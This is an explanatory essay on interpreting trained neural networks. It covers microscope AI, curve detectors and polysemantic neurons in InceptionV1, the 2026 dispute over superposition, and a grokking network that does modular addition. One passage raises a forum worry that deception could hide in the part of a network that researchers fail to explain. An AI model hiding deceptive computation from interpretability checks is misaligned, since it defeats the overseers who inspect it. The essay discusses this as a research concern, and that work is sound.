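# Can people find in a trained neural network what automated search cannot? Eight cases, and the limits of explaining a network after training

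## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those multiplications. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. He says developers set the conditions and then find "vast matrices of billions of numbers" inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

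Researchers often want to know this in order to check or repair the network. But a network that predicts well has presumably learned something about its subject, and researchers could instead examine it to learn about that subject. This is the idea behind *microscope AI*. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an account of the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. One trains a predictive model on data, inspects it to find out what it learned, and uses the findings to decide what to do, "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get translations, but using it as a microscope would give them access to the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. Olah credited the name to a colleague, Nick Cammarata, and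 much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

Part of the appeal was safety, since a model that people only inspect takes no actions. Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) added that developers should verify that the model only predicts and does not also optimise for some goal. It left open whether "enhanced human understanding alone" could replace systems that act. A well-informed person may be enough for a handful of large decisions, but would not be enough for fine motor control or for decisions too small and numerous to hire anyone for. Olah also thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. The proposal therefore depends on people learning a great deal from inspecting the model.

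There is reason to doubt that they would, because training is itself an automated pattern search, meaning a procedure that looks for structure without human judgement during the search. It has gone through far more data than a person could, and the network is the result. Inspecting the network amounts to a second search, this time over its weights, and the phrase "in some automated way" also covers a machine doing that search. By 2026 this was a practical option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites work on interpretability agents (language models that plan and run their own experiments on a network and write up the explanation) and a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating them.

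Whatever automated tools miss in a network may be unreadable for people too. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give several signs that networks and people represent things differently. A model one hundredth the size of the language model GPT-3 beats people at predicting the next piece of a text. Image models tend to recognise an elephant by its hide more than by its shape. Networks predict the structure of a protein from its sequence, which people cannot do. Automated tools could therefore find the readable patterns in a network and leave people who inspect it with only the patterns that nobody can read.

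### A network small enough to read

The vocabulary is easier to follow on an example. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons, A and B, and one output, y:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = A + B

The *weights* are the numbers that multiply each value passed to the next layer. This network has six: 1 and −1 going into A, −1 and 1 going into B, and 1 and 1 going into the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A *neuron* is a single unit, which here adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Its *activation* is the value it takes for a particular input.

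| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 5 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs 1 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Inputs 5 and 3, with A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 5 and 3, with B patched from the run on 1 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows show experiments on the network. *Ablation* removes a component's activation, in this case by setting it to zero. *Patching* replaces it with the same component's activation on another input. Ablating A reduces the output for 5 and 3 from 2 to 0, so A was responsible for that output. Ablating B on that input would change nothing. But B is responsible for the whole output on 1 and 4, so a researcher who tested only 5 and 3 might wrongly conclude that B does nothing.

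A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Neuron A alone represents one feature, how far the first number exceeds the second. Other features are represented across several neurons. For example, the signed difference x₁ − x₂ always equals A − B, so the network represents it as a direction across both neurons. A *circuit* is a set of components and their connections that together carry out one task. This whole network is a single circuit that computes the distance between two numbers.

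In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that large networks also consist of features, that weights join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. They wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In the tiny network, changing B's output weight from 1 to −1 should turn the distance into the signed difference, and it does.

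School algebra can answer every question about a network with six weights. In a large network, researchers have to decide what the parts are before they can describe them. This is harder because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain.

### Explaining afterwards, or building to be readable

*Post-hoc interpretation* means explaining a network after training, as opposed to building it to be readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term more narrowly, dividing the field into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether anyone understands the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else a user can learn from the model, for instance through a caption,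 a picture or a list of similar past cases, and it may be useful without revealing any mechanism.

Lipton noted that the division is not absolute, and research on circuits falls on both sides of it. A researcher who ablates neuron A studies the network after training, but does so to learn how it works. Lipton worried mainly about the other sort of explanation, such as the output of a second system trained to produce the explanations that people would give. That output may sound right and have little to do with the first system's decisions.

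Rudin (2018) went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that when the stakes are high, people should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

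Agreement on predictions is not enough either, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can match the predictions of one that does not. Rudin adds that a readable three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

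This case is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains in performance, and hopes to build some readability into them. Researchers have since extended this kind of work to language models, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, repeats the complaint that post-hoc methods rely on approximations instead of the model's own computation, though it grants that experiments on internal components partly remedy this.

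Rudin's dilemma has less force when the aim is insight. "The distance between two numbers" is a perfectly faithful account of the tiny network, and someone who started with six weights learns something from it, because it describes the function in terms they can use elsewhere. The network may then be redundant, but that doesn't matter to someone who wanted the knowledge.

### What "faithful" should mean

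According to Hubinger, Olah hoped for a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code had to give identical outputs for every input or only capture the important elements. Dai doubted that the first was possible, since networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, and could not see how the second would work either.

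Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Exact identity is nearly impossible, if only because of rounding in computer arithmetic. Goh's working definition was a readable network that could replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights, or delete those that don't affect accuracy, but a readable approximation of the network would not count. On continuity, Goh pointed out that people understand plenty of numerical algorithms.

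That is a demanding standard, but it concerns only results. Two image classifiers can each be right nine times out of ten and fail on different images. Even an explanation that matches every output can describe the mechanism wrongly. For example, "find the larger number and subtract the smaller" gives the tiny network's output for every possible input, but the larger number cannot be computed from A and B, because both activations depend only on the gap between the two numbers.

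A faithful explanation therefore has to match what the network computes on the way to its output. Ablation and patching are the usual checks, but they also need care. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues had proposed for circuits in a language model. They found that a circuit and a smaller circuit inside it can both pass all three tests.

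### Insight into the network and insight into the world

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still mislead people about anything outside it. Lipton recounts the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia, which assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A researcher who finds this rule in the model learns something true about the model. But the claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia is about the world, and a hospital that acted on it would withhold the treatment that kept those patients alive.

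Olah had the second kind of insight in mind for microscope AI, and compared a network to a telescope: we can learn about the telescope by seeing how it magnifies the sky, but what we learn about the stars is the remarkable part. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah also mentioned having studied image classifiers and learned more than anyone needs to know about telling dog breeds apart.

The two kinds of insight need different tests. Experiments on the network can confirm a claim about the network, but a claim about the world needs evidence from outside it, such as a clinical trial or a mathematical proof. A claim about the world can therefore be true even if the claim about the network that led to it is false. For example, a scientist might misread a network, get an idea from the misreading, and confirm the idea by other means.

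### What a person might contribute

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. A person could do some of the work at each step.

First, somebody has to choose the language of description before the search begins. A search over single neurons will find A and B in the tiny network but miss the signed difference, which only a search that allows directions can find. This choice limits what the search can return, so a method that runs automatically may still depend heavily on the person who set it up.

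People's more familiar contribution is proposing hypotheses. A person looks at what activates a component, guesses what it does, and thinks of an experiment that would distinguish that guess from other explanations.

Someone also has to judge the evidence, deciding whether an exception matters, whether a striking result is an artefact and whether a pattern is new. These judgements often depend on knowledge from outside the data. The asthma rule fits the records very well, but seeing what is wrong with it takes some familiarity with hospitals. Sharkey and colleagues observe that microscope AI requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the relevant scientific field, and that few scientists have all three.

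The fourth contribution is a person's own understanding, which is outside the procedure. Lipton compares a bare prediction to an adviser who names a conference for a student's paper without giving reasons, so the student cannot combine the advice with what she already knows. Rudin gives the practical example of COMPAS, which does not take into account how serious the current crime is. A judge who could see this would know to add that information.

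Machines could in principle take over the first three of these tasks, and whether they have is an empirical question whose answer may change from year to year. Nobody can delegate understanding in the same way. This is true by definition, so it does not show that people find anything a search would miss. If an agent does all the work and a scientist reads its report, the scientist has understood something without discovering it.

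### Does a readable world make for a readable network?

All of this assumes that there is something in the network to read. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a common objection, that faithful explanations must grow more complex as the systems they explain do. Another well-known argument against this assumption comes from a participant in an online discussion of *Zoom In*, who brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules about their neighbours. Anyone can predict a single cell one step ahead, but from a random start there is no obvious way to predict it a million steps ahead without running the whole simulation. It is unclear what an interpretability tool for such a system would look like.

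The reply conceded that some computations probably have no readable structure, and gave SHA-256 as an example. SHA-256 is a hash function that converts a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and its designers made sure that the smallest change to the file produces a string with no visible relation to the old one. The physical world, by contrast, contains large structures, such as trees and cars, that recur and behave in similar ways however their small parts are arranged. A network trained on the world may well reflect this structure, while SHA-256 and the Game of Life have no such connection to it. Another participant added that even the Game of Life has a stock of stable patterns, and that a program called Hashlife exploits such redundancy to run it far faster. The design of SHA-256 rules out any comparable shortcut.

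This is a good reason to look inside networks, but it leaves several steps unproved. The world's structure may not match human concepts, and Olah expected networks far more capable than humans to use concepts that are crisp but alien. Even familiar concepts can be hard to find. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post, noted that people understand their own concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain. Training data also has regularities that the world lacks. Some image models identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, which reflects how the fish is usually photographed.

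SHA-256 is readable in one sense, because its specification is public and a programmer can follow every step. But nobody can give a shorter account of which files lead to which strings. Similarly, we might be able to trace every operation in a network and still be unable to summarize what it does.

The argument also doesn't establish how much of a network is readable. A participant in the *Zoom In* discussion worried that researchers would become good at telling stories about 95% of the weights while missing something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. One reply was to rebuild the understood part as a separate program and see how much performance drops. Another was that anything so important would stay hidden only if something were actively obscuring it. A third participant was less sure and thought a relevant part of the computation might be hard to unravel even if nothing were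 obscuring it.

### What would count as evidence

We can show that a person added something only if we know what automation achieves by itself on the same network. A talented researcher's reading is weak evidence of this if nobody also ran an automated search. The comparison also goes out of date, because a researcher who did better than the tools of 2020 might not do better than an interpretability agent of 2026. If a person chose the vocabulary or the data for the automated search, that person deserves some of the credit for its results.

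An explanation should also hold on data that wasn't used to form it. Suppose a researcher had tried the tiny network only on pairs with the larger number first. The explanation "It subtracts the second number from the first" would fit every observation, but for 1 and 4 it would predict −3, while the network gives 3. A claim about the world has to be tested on new data from the world. A match with the network's output is weak evidence for such a claim, because the claim came from studying the network.

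Finally, an explanation should come with a measure of its *residual*, the part of the network's behaviour or activations that it leaves out. A low figure can be misleading. If we add a third neuron, C = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 100), to the tiny network and add its activation to the output, "the distance between two numbers" is still exactly right for every pair that sums to 100 or less, because C is zero. But for 60 and 50, the network outputs 20, although the distance is 10. A researcher who tested only small numbers would report no residual.

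Residuals are also hard to compare between networks. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the same error score, here a measure of how far the output probabilities have shifted, probably corresponds to far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, a much weaker language model. Bushnaq advises researchers who replace a model with an approximate reconstruction to spend some time talking to the degraded version and find out how it is worse.

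## Reading the neurons of an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to pick the right label for a picture. *Zoom In* takes its examples from this network and draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. InceptionV1 has only around 10,000 neurons, so Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, hoped a group could go through them one at a time.

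Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divides the job into understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because we can't interpret a weight without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to. For example, a large positive weight between two neurons makes sense if we know that one responds to wheels and the other to cars.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

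Two automated procedures supplied much of the raw material. For *dataset examples*, a program runs a large set of photographs through the network and sorts them by how strongly they activate a given neuron. For *feature visualisation*, a program generates an image, starting from random noise. It calculates how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed while the image changes.

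If the photographs that activate a neuron most all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to the dogs or to the grass. A visualisation can help show which, because the program adds only what raises the activation. But the result is an extreme case that may not resemble any real photograph, and it can miss a second kind of input that also activates the neuron. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the visualisation showed a dog's head with impossible anatomy. The photographs confirmed that the neuron responds to dog heads, whichever way the dog is facing.

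Neither procedure produces a description, so someone has to propose one after looking at the pictures and then think of a way to test it.

### How a curve detector works

Layer 3b, fairly early in the network, contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

InceptionV1 applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, so a neuron has one activation per position. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier detector to the curve detector, with one weight for each nearby position where the earlier detector might be active. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the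 weights around them are zero or slightly negative.

Suppose, for example, that five positions on the arc have a weight of 1 and the other twenty have a weight of −0.25. A matching curve activates the early detector at all five positions, for a total of 5. A fragment that covers two of them gives only 2. A busy texture that activates the early detector everywhere gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the texture doesn't activate the later neuron.

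Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, which further sharpens the response. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

The researchers tested this account in several ways. They drew artificial curves and found that each detector responded near its own orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its activation fell and the next detector's rose. They also found that later neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes containing curves use the curve detectors. Finally, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and got detectors that behaved much like the trained ones. This is the most convincing test, because if they had misunderstood the mechanism, the detectors they built probably wouldn't have worked.

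The researchers did not know what the many smaller weights leading into the curve detectors do. They also could not rule out that something other than curves activates these neurons on rare occasions.

### Features that nobody expected

A program with a list of plausible concepts might also have found the curve detectors, since most people would guess that an image classifier detects curves. *High-low frequency detectors* are a better example of what people can add. These neurons respond when one side of a small patch is full of fine detail and the other is smooth, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated such neurons and found them confusing at first. *Zoom In* presents them as perhaps a small success for the hope that networks will teach people new abstractions, and some neuroscientists suggested that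 brains might contain them too. A fixed list of known concepts would have missed them, but a more open-ended search might have found them.

The circuit for dog heads was also a surprise. It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right, although the network could have recognised a head from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The two pathways run in parallel through three layers and inhibit each other, before later neurons respond to heads facing either way. "Dog head" would be a correct label for those later neurons, but it wouldn't explain how the network detects dog heads, which the researchers learned by following the weights.

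They also saw curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other vision networks, including some trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Other neurons were harder to describe. Neuron 55 of layer 4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* when it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle property cats and cars share, because feature visualisation had produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of such a property.

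Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately.

A circuit for cars seemed to explain where such neurons come from. One neuron in layer 4c responds to cars because its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, this neuron feeds into several neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs, and no neuron there detects only cars. Since the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed it with other features, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the mixing served a purpose. They called it *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing some features with a combination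 of neurons instead of one each.

### Three features in two neurons

A layer with only two neurons, P and Q, can illustrate the idea. Suppose that a dog activates P, a cat activates Q, and a car activates both. On a graph with P along the horizontal axis and Q along the vertical one, the dog points right, the cat points up and the car points diagonally between them. Later neurons can recover all three features:

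dog = max(0, P − Q)

cat = max(0, Q − P)

car = max(0, P + Q − 1)

| In the picture | P | Q | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A dog and a cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are right, so two neurons can store three features. The last row is wrong because a dog and a cat together produce the same activations as a car. Superposition therefore works only if features that share neurons rarely appear together.

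With only two neurons, the direction for the car has to lie at 45 degrees to the directions for both animals. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A large layer could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two of them.

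Anyone who studied P by itself would find a neuron that responds to dogs and cars, but no connection between the two. If real networks are like this, researchers need to recover the underlying directions and read those instead of neurons. For this reason, many turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of separate features.

The example also shows that evidence of superposition must include both cars activating P and Q and some later neuron computing something like P + Q − 1. Without that later computation, the network has stored the car but never uses it.

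### Do better networks become easier to read?

Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views included a curve for how legibility might change as networks improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the full concepts the task needs, so they represent confused versions instead. Legibility rises again as models approach human ability and their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond human ability, it falls as the concepts become alien.

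*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports a 2023 experiment by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel. Participants saw some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images they thought would activate it more. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and the most recent models seemed to be harder.

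In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Brendel and David Klindt automated the test. A program makes the participant's choice by measuring how similar the new images look to the examples. Its scores correlated well with those from people, and because it needed no participants, the researchers could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units. Units within a single model also tended to become less readable as its accuracy improved during training.

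These results don't show the rise in the middle of Olah's curve, but they don't refute it, because nobody has said where on the curve a particular classifier belongs. All of these models might lie on the first downward slope, or all might be past the peak. The test also only requires people to tell which images belong together, not to explain why. And it examines one unit at a time, so a network that stored clear concepts as directions across many neurons would score badly.

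The automated score also replaces part of the work people did. People were needed to show what a readable unit is, and after that a similarity measure could do the matching without them. But neither version of the test explains a unit. A high score indicates that there is something to find in the unit, and somebody still has to work out what it is.

### Neural networks that are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the best-known examples of polysemanticity and superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread both the cat and car neuron and the car circuit. Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, presented the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

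A Chinese news report, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how the doubts arose. Feature visualisation had improved several times since 2009, and each time some neurons that had looked chaotic became clearer. Cammarata began to suspect that the tools were also why the remaining neurons looked chaotic. Visualisation programs search for the highest activation, and because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, they tend to add whiskers and fur. Researchers had mistaken these additions for what the neuron detected.

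Cammarata's team made two changes. They kept the visualisation closer to the path that activations follow for real photographs, and they looked at what inhibits a neuron as well as what excites it. On this evidence, 4e:55 detects V shapes. According to Leiphone, it responds to a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

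A V shape is the kind of shared property that *Zoom In* had ruled out. The foxes and fireboats are better evidence for it than the cats and cars, because it explains why they activate the neuron and the old description doesn't. It also fits the finding that round things inhibit the neuron. The new description could be tested with artificial images, like the curves used in 2020. If it is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate 4e:55, and a cat whose face has a round outline should activate it less. The new description must also account for the furry legs.

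Cammarata's team used AI agents to re-examine the car circuit by tracing its signals and ablating parts of it. Leiphone reports that they found the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. Dogs often face the camera in photographs, and so do some cars. The signal continues into the circuits for classifying both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination that was thought to hide the car. In the small example, P and Q respond to the car, but nothing computes P + Q − 1. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

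### Blaming the architecture

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been even more discouraging than 4e:55, because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and says that weak tools then made those layers look incoherent. Engineers have since changed how they build deep networks, to help the later layers learn. When Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

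Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together, so Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Leiphone describes a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, and one, for curves and rings, had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

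The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Packing features together helps only if they rarely occur in the same picture, and almost every photograph contains curves and edges at many angles. Under the theory, packing is therefore unlikely in this layer and more likely in the later ones, where the features are things like dogs and cars. The range of sizes is a better test because it covers those layers too.

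Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. In Leiphone's example, a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers may extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron arbitrary. Cammarata reports retraining InceptionV1 in its original form, following the least readable neurons as they developed, and finding that even these spread to related things.

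But the explanation makes it easier for a neuron to count as readable. *Zoom In* would have called a neuron that responds to rapeseed, dogs and broccoli polysemantic, because those things don't belong together. If a history of reasonable steps is enough to connect them, the same neuron can count as readable. People are also good at inventing such histories afterwards, and could do so for almost any two objects. Records of training offer some protection, because they show whether the neuron went through the intermediate stages. Predicting a neuron's next branch before it appears would be a stronger test.

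The 99 to 100% figure also depends on such decisions. Cammarata advises against relying much on any single score for how clean a network is, and notes that such scores change with what counts as a single thing and whether weak activations are included.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues. According to Leiphone, when Cammarata was asked whether the approach would work for future architectures, he said that the better a model performs, the easier it is to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite across hundreds of models. Both could be right about what they measured, since Cammarata changed the architecture of one network while keeping its size and data the same, whereas models in a large collection differ in many ways at once. Cammarata's team also used newer visualisations and allowed broad descriptions, while the matching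 test depends on whether images look alike. A similarity measure might well rate a fox's face and the spray from a fireboat as very different, even though they share a V shape. Running the automated score on Cammarata's retrained networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

### The objections

The essay attracted a lot of attention, but some of the field's leading researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the public would get an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the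 work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news has limits, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If later parts of a network depend on combinations that no single neuron represents, a complete set of neuron descriptions would leave out those combinations.

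Potts's complaint is fair as a criticism of the broad claim about neural networks, which the essay calls a hypothesis. It is less fair as a criticism of the account of 4e:55, which makes definite predictions about one neuron in an old network that others can study. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Even if 99% of the neurons in a layer have good descriptions, we may know very little about how they work together, and Olah's second step, understanding the weights, would remain.

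The argument has since moved to language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, supported Cammarata, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, so even if every neuron is readable, a larger model has more to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

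### What the people contributed

The automated tools of 2020 produced pictures and rankings. People recognised the high-low frequency detectors, saw the arc in the weights of the curve detectors and discovered that the network processes left-facing and right-facing dogs separately. The tools' output included none of these findings, but a machine might have been able to make them. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out some of the experiments on the same circuits.

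People also made the mistakes. The programs produced pictures of neuron 4e:55 with whiskers in them, but it was researchers who decided that cats and cars had nothing in common. They also interpreted part of the car circuit as a hiding place, based on a single example. An automated tool of that time would not have made this error, because such tools did not propose theories.

Cammarata's reversal doesn't apply to everything in *Zoom In*. The curve detectors had passed many different tests, including the reconstruction by hand. The verdict on 4e:55 relied heavily on feature visualisation, and Cammarata now says that the theory about the car circuit assumed a readout that doesn't exist. The same team studied the same network in both cases, but its claims were better supported where it had tested them in more ways. A reader in 2020 could have noticed this difference, but many researchers took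 the car circuit as a reason to stop reading neurons directly.

A person was also important in correcting the error. Researchers had used matching scores to rank units by legibility for years, but the scores gave no indication that 4e:55 detects a V. Cammarata noticed that each new tool made the neurons look cleaner, and used this to question a conclusion that much of the field had accepted. The new reading still needs to be tested by people who didn't propose it.

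## Small networks that do modular arithmetic

Whether neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes depends partly on what people count as a V. Arithmetic requires less judgement, because every question has one right answer and researchers can run a small network on every possible input. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

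In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The network's *embedding* turns each input number into a list of 128 values. An attention step combines the lists for the two inputs, and 512 neurons process the result. A final set of weights then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

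The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but kept failing on the rest, so it had presumably memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly started getting the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

### Addition as rotation

The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with no indication of their order. During training, it arranged them around circles. Suppose the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The *frequency* k is how many times the sequence goes around the circle. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo p, because full turns don't change a position on the circle.

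The embedding stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two inputs, approximately following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The final weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

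cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the network can store them as weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer.

For example, when p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so a = 3 is at 216 degrees and b = 4 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144, the position of 2. The table gives the score for each answer at this frequency and at k = 2.

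| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding the second widens the margin, which matters more for larger p. With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

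### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were large in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. A sum of five cosines, each with one adjustable number, accounted for 95% of the variation in the about 1.4 million scores that the network produces over all possible inputs.

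The researchers then found that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the network's error fell by 70%. They also removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons influence the scores, and the network then did worse than random guessing.

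The ablations show that the network relies on these frequencies. But the reconstruction performs better than the original network, so the network also computes something that slightly hurts its performance, and the explanation leaves this out. It also doesn't account for the 79 neurons that don't closely follow one frequency.

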